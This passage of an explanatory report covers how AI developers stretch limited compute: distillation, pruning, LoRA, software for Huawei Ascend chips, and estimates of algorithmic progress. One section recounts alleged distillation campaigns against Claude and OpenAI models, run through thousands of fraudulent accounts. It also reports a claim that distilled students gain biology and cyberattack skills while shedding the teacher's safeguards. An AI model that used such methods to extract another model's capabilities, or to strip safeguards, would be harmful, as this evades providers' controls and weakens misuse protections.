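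The two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and the larger Pro, have a similar gap. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks if it can write more intermediate steps, but does worse on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. Even before distillation, the base version of Flash correctly answered 30% of the questions in a test of simple facts, compared with 55% for Pro's. Storing facts takes parameters, so a student model with too few can't hold all the facts stored in its teacher.

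A student can also outperform its teacher, particularly if the student was more capable to begin with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on the error-filled answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a modified loss that allowed confident predictions even when they differed from the teacher's, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The weak teacher had mostly brought out abilities that GPT-4 already had. The gains were much smaller in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

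Imitation works worst on tasks that the teacher's examples don't cover. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of their outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and not its knowledge, and on tasks that the examples barely covered, they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

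Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that distillation now transfers more than that. In its internal research, a student trained on a frontier model's reasoning improves even in fields that the examples hardly mention, including biology and cyberattacks, but doesn't acquire the teacher's safeguards. The claim is plausible, because examples with written-out reasoning teach a method that applies to many problems, and the models in the 2023 study learned mostly from short answers. But Anthropic gives no scores or dataset sizes for this research, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. The models distilled from R1 support the weaker claim that reasoning transfers well within maths, science and coding, which their examples covered.

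### Cutting down and adapting an existing model

A developer with a model's weights can also remove the parts that contribute least. In NVIDIA's Minitron project (2024), engineers ran about a thousand sample texts through the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 and measured how strongly its neurons, attention heads and other components responded. They removed those with the weakest responses until 8 billion parameters remained. This damaged the model, so they then trained it on 94 billion tokens to match the original's outputs.

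NVIDIA reported that the result was about as good as other open models of its size, such as Llama 3 8B. By the formula above, retraining took about 7 × 10^21 operations, 1% of the 7 × 10^23 used to train the original model on 8 trillion tokens. The saving is much smaller if the original model's training is included. NVIDIA calculated that training a family of models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters from scratch would take 1.8 times as much compute as producing them this way.

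Pruning suits sparse models because most of their parameters are in experts, and each token uses only a few of these. Cerebras' *REAP* (2025) removes whole experts without retraining. It reports almost no loss on coding tasks after cutting half the experts from models such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. That nearly halves the memory needed, but the number of active parameters stays the same. Experts that seem useless for coding may also matter for other tasks.

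Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, adapts a model without changing its original weights. For each large matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses their product as a correction:

W' = W + B × A

If W has 7,168 rows and columns, it contains 51 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 229,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Each token still passes forward and backward through the whole model, but skipping the gradients for the frozen weights reduces the work from 6 operations per parameter to about 4. The memory savings are much larger. At 12 bytes per parameter, ordinary training of a 32-billion-parameter model needs 384 gigabytes before it processes any text. The frozen weights take up about 18 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, and the corrections add little.

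Fine-tuning such a model on 10 million tokens with LoRA takes about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the compute that trained the original. A single H100 could do it in an hour. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA usually did worse than full fine-tuning at teaching new material in programming and maths, although the model kept more of its earlier abilities.

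### Who pays for the teacher

With these methods, whoever trained the original model has already done much of the computing. When a developer distils a model through a paid service, the seller's chips also run the inference that generates the training answers.

The price of those answers is a poor measure of the resources that went into producing them. At a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens of worked solutions would cost $60,000. Training a frontier model costs many thousands of times as much, and the seller spreads that cost over all its customers.

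The student's developer still needs some compute to run the finished model, and someone must have trained the base model it started from. The developer also depends on a teacher that already has the desired ability. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a Qwen model on OpenAI's outputs warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes their work, which used about 5,000 answers from o1 to make 10,750 training examples in two languages.

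Counting only the operations used to train a student model leaves out the teacher model's compute. The law may not count that compute toward a threshold, and even if it does, regulators need a way to check compliance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify that developers haven't used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

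### The dispute over closed American models

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. In 2026, both accused Chinese developers of using outputs this way on a large scale.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) argues that DeepSeek probably distilled a strong American model, because the alternative was paying many people to write and rate answers. It adds that certainty is "most likely impossible", because language models' outputs are probabilistic. In material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that its base model's web data contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that it had not deliberately added any during the last phase of pretraining.

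The companies that run the closed models have better evidence, because they can see which users send which requests. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which describes operations that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

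Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic extended its accusations to seven companies in September.

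| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June–July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March–April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
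| SenseTime | – | no figure |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

It is hard to judge from the totals how useful the exchanges were for training. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February allegation are less than a fifth of that number. But a coding agent can produce dozens of exchanges in a single task, and some of the alleged use was grading or cleaning data rather than copying answers. Anthropic can see from its logs what an account asked for, but it can't directly see how much the answers improved a finished model.

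In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation the "critical core" of their development and said the Chinese government likely knew about it.

Parts of this advisory don't fit the known dates. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August or September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so most of the listed models could only have helped with later updates. The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic describes only one attempt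 to do so, by Zhipu, which gave up. These problems don't refute the general accusation, for which the agencies may have unpublished evidence, but they make the advisory weak support for claims about particular models.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the rental price of chips for V3's official training, and DeepSeek states in its report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Buying the teacher model's answers would probably have added little to it. The large missing cost is the teacher's development, which DeepSeek wouldn't have paid for in any case.

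DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot later told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model had improved through changes to the architecture, not distillation. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

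According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. A Chinese policy package from January 2026 encourages distillation for use in manufacturing but contains no instruction to use American models.

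Critics also point out that American developers trained on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) compares the accusations to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Copying between models also goes in both directions. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own.

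The US government at first responded mostly with warnings. In April, the White House promised to act against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic alleges in a letter to lawmakers, covered by Lawfare, that Alibaba began a campaign within weeks of that promise and had collected 28.8 million exchanges by early June. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In its September advisory, the government told AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that, by mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

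The AI companies' own defences may have had more effect. Anthropic now shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning rather than the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that such measures and new chip restrictions threatened Chinese developers' release schedules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the loss of outputs from American models to slow intermediate releases first, because these rely on post-training, the stage that refines a finished base model. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for new flagship models, which need large pretraining runs.

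## Software for chips from other makers

Developers who can't buy enough NVIDIA chips can turn to other makers, which in China are mainly Huawei and Alibaba. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more memory than the H100 and nearly 80% of its 16-bit arithmetic rate. But engineers wrote most AI software for NVIDIA's hardware, so a model that runs well on an H100 may run far slower on an Ascend chip, or crash, until someone rewrites the parts of the software closest to the chip.

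### From a command to a running chip

Developers usually describe a model in Python, with commands such as "multiply these two matrices". A kernel is a small program that carries out one of these commands on the chip, and a compiler translates the kernel into the chip's own instructions. A communication library moves data between chips.

A good kernel can be over 200 times as fast as a naive one. Suppose an Ascend 950DT multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 0.28 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. If the kernel fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, it would move 275 gigabytes, which takes 69 milliseconds. Good kernels avoid this by splitting the matrices into tiles. A kernel that computes the result in 256 × 256 tiles reads each number only 16 times instead of 4,096. Moving the data then takes 0.27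 milliseconds, and the chip can do this while it does the arithmetic.

The best tile size for a kernel depends on how much fast memory is next to the arithmetic units, which differs between chips. The Ascend 910 also has separate types of core, so kernels designed for an H100 suit it poorly. Large models need many kernels. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model would have required hundreds of small standard operations, most of which DeepSeek replaced with its own combined kernels.

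Starting a kernel also takes time. The server's CPU first checks that the inputs have the right shape and format. These checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds until DeepSeek cut them to less than one. If a model starts 1,000 kernels per token (an assumed number) and the chip waits 50 microseconds for each, a user gets at most 20 tokens per second, however fast the chip is.

A new kernel can also be subtly wrong. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the BF16 format, numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Kernels usually add in higher precision, which shrinks these differences without removing them. An engineer who gets a slightly different answer on a new chip can't immediately tell whether the difference comes from harmless rounding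 or from a bug that could ruin a training run weeks later.

DeepSeek dealt with this by fixing the order of the additions. Its kernels produce identical bits every time they run, so if the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the step and look for the cause. They can also check a new kernel's output bit for bit against that of a hand-written NVIDIA kernel. Fixing the order ruled out some standard ways of splitting work across a chip, and DeepSeek had to recover the lost speed with other optimisations.

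Some faults appear only under heavy load. The *Release Notes* (2026) for the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, warn that a four-machine deployment of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 may hang in tests with 140,000-token texts. A hang affects only some users of a service, but it can stop thousands of chips in a training run.

### CUDA, CANN and TileLang

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips, with compilers, libraries of ready-made kernels, and tools for developing and testing programs. A companion library called NCCL handles communication between chips. Most teams use this software without writing any of it.

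CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA for Ascend chips, and it includes a communication library called HCCL. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* cites a Huawei researcher who said CANN made Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use, and a Chinese developer who compared work on the older 910B to a road full of pitfalls. Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their training code to Ascend and keep it running. Smaller customers are less likely to get this help.

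Huawei has since opened part of its compiler to outsiders. Open Source For You describes AscendNPU IR, an intermediate format between programming languages and Ascend's instructions. Developers who write kernels in Triton, a language widely used on NVIDIA chips, can use it to compile them for Ascend.

TileLang is a language for writing kernels that isn't tied to one maker's chips. The programmer describes the tiles and what to do with each, and the compiler works out many of the details, such as memory layout. Each chipmaker supplies a backend, the part that generates code for its own hardware. DeepSeek uses TileLang heavily but doesn't own it. The language became public in January 2025, and an Ascend backend followed that September.

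Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) points out that TileLang covers only one part of what CUDA does. TileLang makes kernels easier to write for different chips, but a team still needs communication libraries and debugging tools. A kernel that runs on two chips may also need separate tuning for each to run fast. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in 2025 with both TileLang and CUDA kernels and recommended TileLang for prototyping.

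### DeepSeek's Ascend libraries

DeepSeek's method for overlapping communication with arithmetic already worked on NVIDIA and Huawei chips when V4 came out, but the company published only the CUDA version. On 30 September 2026, it released two libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices, and DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to experts on other chips and collects the results. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to three existing projects, including FlashMLA, which computes latent attention.

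Both libraries closely follow the interfaces of their NVIDIA versions, meaning the names and inputs that other programs use to call them. DeepGEMM-Ascend even keeps the original's package name, so developers can keep the lines that call the library and maintain one copy of the model's code for both types of chip.

DeepSeek had to rewrite the kernels behind the interface. Other developers benefit most if their software already uses DeepSeek's libraries. They must still port any kernels of their own, decide how to divide the model across a network with different wiring, and check the numerical results.

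Few developers can use the release so far. Both libraries require the Ascend 950 series, so owners of the 910C can't use them, and DeepEP-Ascend also needs a particular type of Huawei link. DeepSeek ran its benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that it says isn't publicly distributed, and Exame reports that engineers had tuned the DeepEP-Ascend setup by hand. The benchmarks also tested single components, so they don't measure how fast a complete model would train.

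The evidence for inference is better. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the framework behind its own services, on 20 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December, it added its production code for Huawei's Ascend chips. That code already serves the model V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users, running on 950DT chips in a Huawei system called UBL128, which, judging by its name, links 128 of them. The public code leaves out some parts of a full online service, such as the cache system and load balancing, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

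DeepSeek also published data from live operation, where prompts averaged 98,000 tokens. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* compares the 950DT with an unnamed rival. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as an NVIDIA Blackwell chip and is the source of the prompt-processing speeds.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 |
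| Prompt tokens processed per second, per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Revenue per chip and hour at off-peak prices (yuan) | 118 | about 320 |

One 950DT would need almost four seconds to process 98,000 tokens at the speed in the table. The waits were only a quarter of a second, probably because most of each prompt was already in the cache or several chips shared the work.

Software produced much of this performance. TecnoAndroid reports that each 950DT's output rose from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800, with slightly less delay per token. DeepSeek improved its kernels and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. The 950DT still generates about 30% as much text as a GB200 at the same responsiveness.

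Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had estimated that four Ascend chips could replace one Blackwell. Measured by revenue, the number of Ascend chips needed is now closer to three. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about half as much as NVIDIA's B300. If the Blackwell costs the same as a B300, the Ascend earns about a quarter less than the Blackwell per dollar spent on chips. But DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it pays for chips, electricity or maintenance, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the operating data.

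### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. NVIDIA's standard rack joins 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips, using copper cables within each rack and optical links between racks.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips, too many for such a network. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy of 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while data for distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested. The advertised bandwidth is how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast data reaches any particular chip. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much data gets through when the whole system is busy.

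Software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic local. In their 2025 paper *Pangu Ultra MoE*, described below, Huawei's engineers did this by handling traffic between servers and traffic within a server as separate steps, and overlapping each with computation to hide the delay. A mixture of experts suits large systems fairly well, because each chip holds only a few experts and has more memory left for users' caches. But if tokens have to cross the whole system, adding chips helps less and less.

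The main drawback is high electricity use. SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as NVIDIA's 72-chip rack. Its peak arithmetic rate is less than twice as high, so it uses more than twice as much energy per operation. The optical modules add to the power draw, and chips made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC use more power and have more defects than foreign ones, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

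More chips also mean more failures. In the simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo, each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a run on 2,048 chips is interrupted every 4.3 hours and one on 6,000 chips every 1.5 hours. If restarting and repeating lost work takes 15 minutes each time, the smaller cluster loses about 6% of its time and the larger one 17%. Real failure rates could be quite different, and this estimate leaves out switches and optical modules, which also fail.

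### Training on Chinese chips

Huawei's chips are better suited to inference than to training. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200. But arithmetic speed matters more for training, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 chips of the 950 series to match one Blackwell in arithmetic. Training runs also last for weeks, which gives rare software faults time to appear.

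Huawei has published the most detailed account of a large training run. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a sparse model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's Pangu Team simulated around 10,000 possible designs and chose one that suited the hardware. The chosen design has 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, like DeepSeek-V3, but is slightly wider. A wider model makes better use of Ascend chips because they have a lot of computing power relative to their bandwidth.

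The simulator underestimated running time by about 10%. It predicted 15.5 seconds for a complete forward and backward pass that took 17.2 seconds in the real run.

The team also changed the training software to cope with limited memory, recomputing some intermediate results and temporarily moving others to the servers' ordinary memory. Another program predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to balance the load.

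| Run | Chips | Utilisation | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before the changes | about 4,000 Ascend | 18.9% | 610,000 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after the changes | about 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% | 1,460,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 43.7% | 3,160,000 |

The first two rows are consistent, because throughput per chip and utilisation both rose by a factor of 1.6. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is less exact, because DeepSeek trained mostly in 8 bits, but the models are similar enough to give an idea of the gap. Each H800 processed tokens over six times as fast as each Ascend. At Huawei's rate, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 117 days on 6,000 Ascend chips, compared with 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s.

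Huawei says the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. It also claims that most of the same improvements raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms for a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). These papers show in detail how a large run on Ascend can work, but Huawei had its own engineers, its own chips and a model designed to fit them, advantages that an outside developer lacks. Outsiders also can't confirm such claims by testing the finished model, because they can't tell from its parameters which chips computed them.

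The best-known attempt by an outside developer to train a model on Ascend chips failed. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its planned R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI writes that they couldn't complete a single training run. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA for training and kept Ascend for inference.

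DeepSeek made the same division for V4, which came out in April 2026. It adapted the model to run on Huawei chips, but two unnamed semiconductor industry sources told The New York Times that DeepSeek had trained it on NVIDIA chips. According to The Business Times, which carried the story, it wasn't clear how DeepSeek had got access to those chips, and the company didn't respond to questions.

In June, a team led by Huawei claimed to have done post-training for the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The chips would have enough memory, since the training state for the weights takes about 19 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, which fits on 150 of them. But Tom's Hardware found no benchmarks, running time or comparison with NVIDIA hardware. Post-training also usually takes much less computing than the original training run. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap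 for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

Other Chinese companies have made narrower claims. Ant Group reported in 2025 that training its 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus model on lower-specification chips reduced computing costs by about 20%, but its paper identifies the chips only by letters. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator far smaller than its main language models, entirely on Huawei chips.

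Alibaba made a bigger claim on 19 November 2026, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the next Qwen model was training on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). A listed company has reason to be careful with such statements, but Wu gave no number of chips or performance figures and did not rule out using NVIDIA chips for part of the training. He also said that Alibaba's in-house computing would take on training and inference "gradually", as Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports. Two of T-Head's newer chips won't enter mass production until 2027.

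DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, could be a better test because the company usually publishes detailed technical reports. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper that spoke to several industry sources. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) says the 950 would be the main hardware. According to Exame, The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted to begin training on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026. It also reported that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices and taking its suggestions for future chips. DeepSeek hasn't announced that V5 training has begun.

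DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. If all of them worked on a single training run at the 30% utilisation Huawei reported, they would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly 19 times as many as V4-Pro's pretraining took. But 160,000 chips is half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek needs some of its chips to serve users. Nobody has shown that Huawei's software can hold 30% utilisation on a cluster more than 25 times the size of the one in its Pangu paper.

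## How fast efficiency improves, and at what scale

A developer who can't get more chips or faster ones can still benefit from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the only factor in the formula for effective compute without an obvious ceiling. Estimates of how fast it rises range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because there is little data and partly because the same improvement can help a developer with a huge cluster a lot and a developer with a few chips hardly at all.

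### A gain that depends on the budget

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set a record in recognising images. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that by 2019 it took 44 times fewer operations to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy. This factor, called a compute-equivalent gain, corresponds to efficiency doubling every 16 months.

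The figure of 44 applies to a single level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the gain as a function of the compute budget, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C).

The table shows f(C) for two invented methods. Method 1 has a gain of 4 at every scale. Method 2 has a gain of (C / 10^18)^0.25, which grows with compute.

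| Operations used by the old method | Gain of method 1 | Gain of method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 4 | 32 |

Method 1 is the better choice at the scales in the first two rows. At the scale in the last row, method 2 saves 97% of the compute, compared with 75% for method 1. A researcher who could test both methods only at 10^18 operations would see no benefit in method 2 and might discard it.

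The choice of target has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that Hernandez and Brown's method shows small efficiency gains for easy targets, because old methods can reach them with slightly more compute. For hard targets, better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the improvement, because old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach them.

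### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes reasoning models and most current post-training work.

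It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Those with the most compute may also have had the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the estimate, calls this objection by the economist Parker Whitfill potentially "devastating". Correcting for it could reduce the estimated rate of progress by a factor of up to nine.

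Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different measure of performance. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Models within a family share the same methods, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each family. It averaged 0.168 over three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

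The result depends heavily on k, because the less compute adds to capability, the more of the observed progress better methods must explain. The first two Llama families give rates of 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Each family contributed only four models. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that k stays the same over time, so their method can't detect gains that grow with scale.

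The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants governments to be able to restrain AI development. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each score. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in an average that used his own weights for the different scores.

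The individual rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on Scher's post argued that this wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the critic withdrew the second objection. Other problems remain. Newer models are more likely to be optimised for benchmarks, and some have probably seen test questions in training.

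| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | 10× | 2–50× | 12 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× | 10 or 7 months |

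The range in the first row includes a later update with more data. The 10-fold figure in the third row is the reviewer's best guess for all training, including post-training. The range in the last row is for Scher's overall estimate of 20-fold, which also draws on other studies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates near the low end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, and a study of the prices of running models found about 3-fold after correcting for cheaper hardware and competition.

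The evidence supports "several-fold a year" better than any particular number, so Barnett (2026) uses the whole range from 3- to 60-fold in *The Closing Window*.

### Catching up is different from leading

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to match an existing model. Researchers can calculate this from models' release dates, scores and training compute. Frontier progress is how much better the most capable models would become if compute stayed fixed and only methods improved. It is harder to measure because someone would have to train a huge model with old methods for comparison.

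Catching up can be faster because the second developer knows the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the first one reached it, and can often train on the first model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That counts as a more than 30-fold efficiency gain for catching up, but it didn't help anyone build a model better than the teacher. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because compute from other sources, such as a teacher model, could distort the link between a model's capability and its own training compute. Scher included them because developers catching up will use whatever models are available.

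As a check on his result, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. This corresponds to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model writes far more tokens per answer and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

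For a developer with little compute, the catch-up rate is more relevant. With a hundredth of a leader's compute, it could match the leader's current model after 13 months if its efficiency improves 60-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold, or just over four years at 3-fold. The leader will have advanced by then. The follower also needs access to the leader's outputs or published methods, so it doesn't fully control its own pace.

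Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the index with the least training compute would have used about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of what DeepSeek used. His 80% range ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23. Scher and the critic disagree about the method, but both of their estimates imply that the compute needed to match a given model falls more than 10-fold a year, at least as measured by benchmarks.

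### Why individual gains don't multiply

These estimates don't identify which inventions produced the progress. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested which ones work without large amounts of compute. They trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one component at a time.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
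|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps intermediate results in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (records the positions of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (less memory traffic) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent, because they helped at both sizes, and the last two compute-dependent, because they hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. They conclude that hardware limits can't stop all progress.

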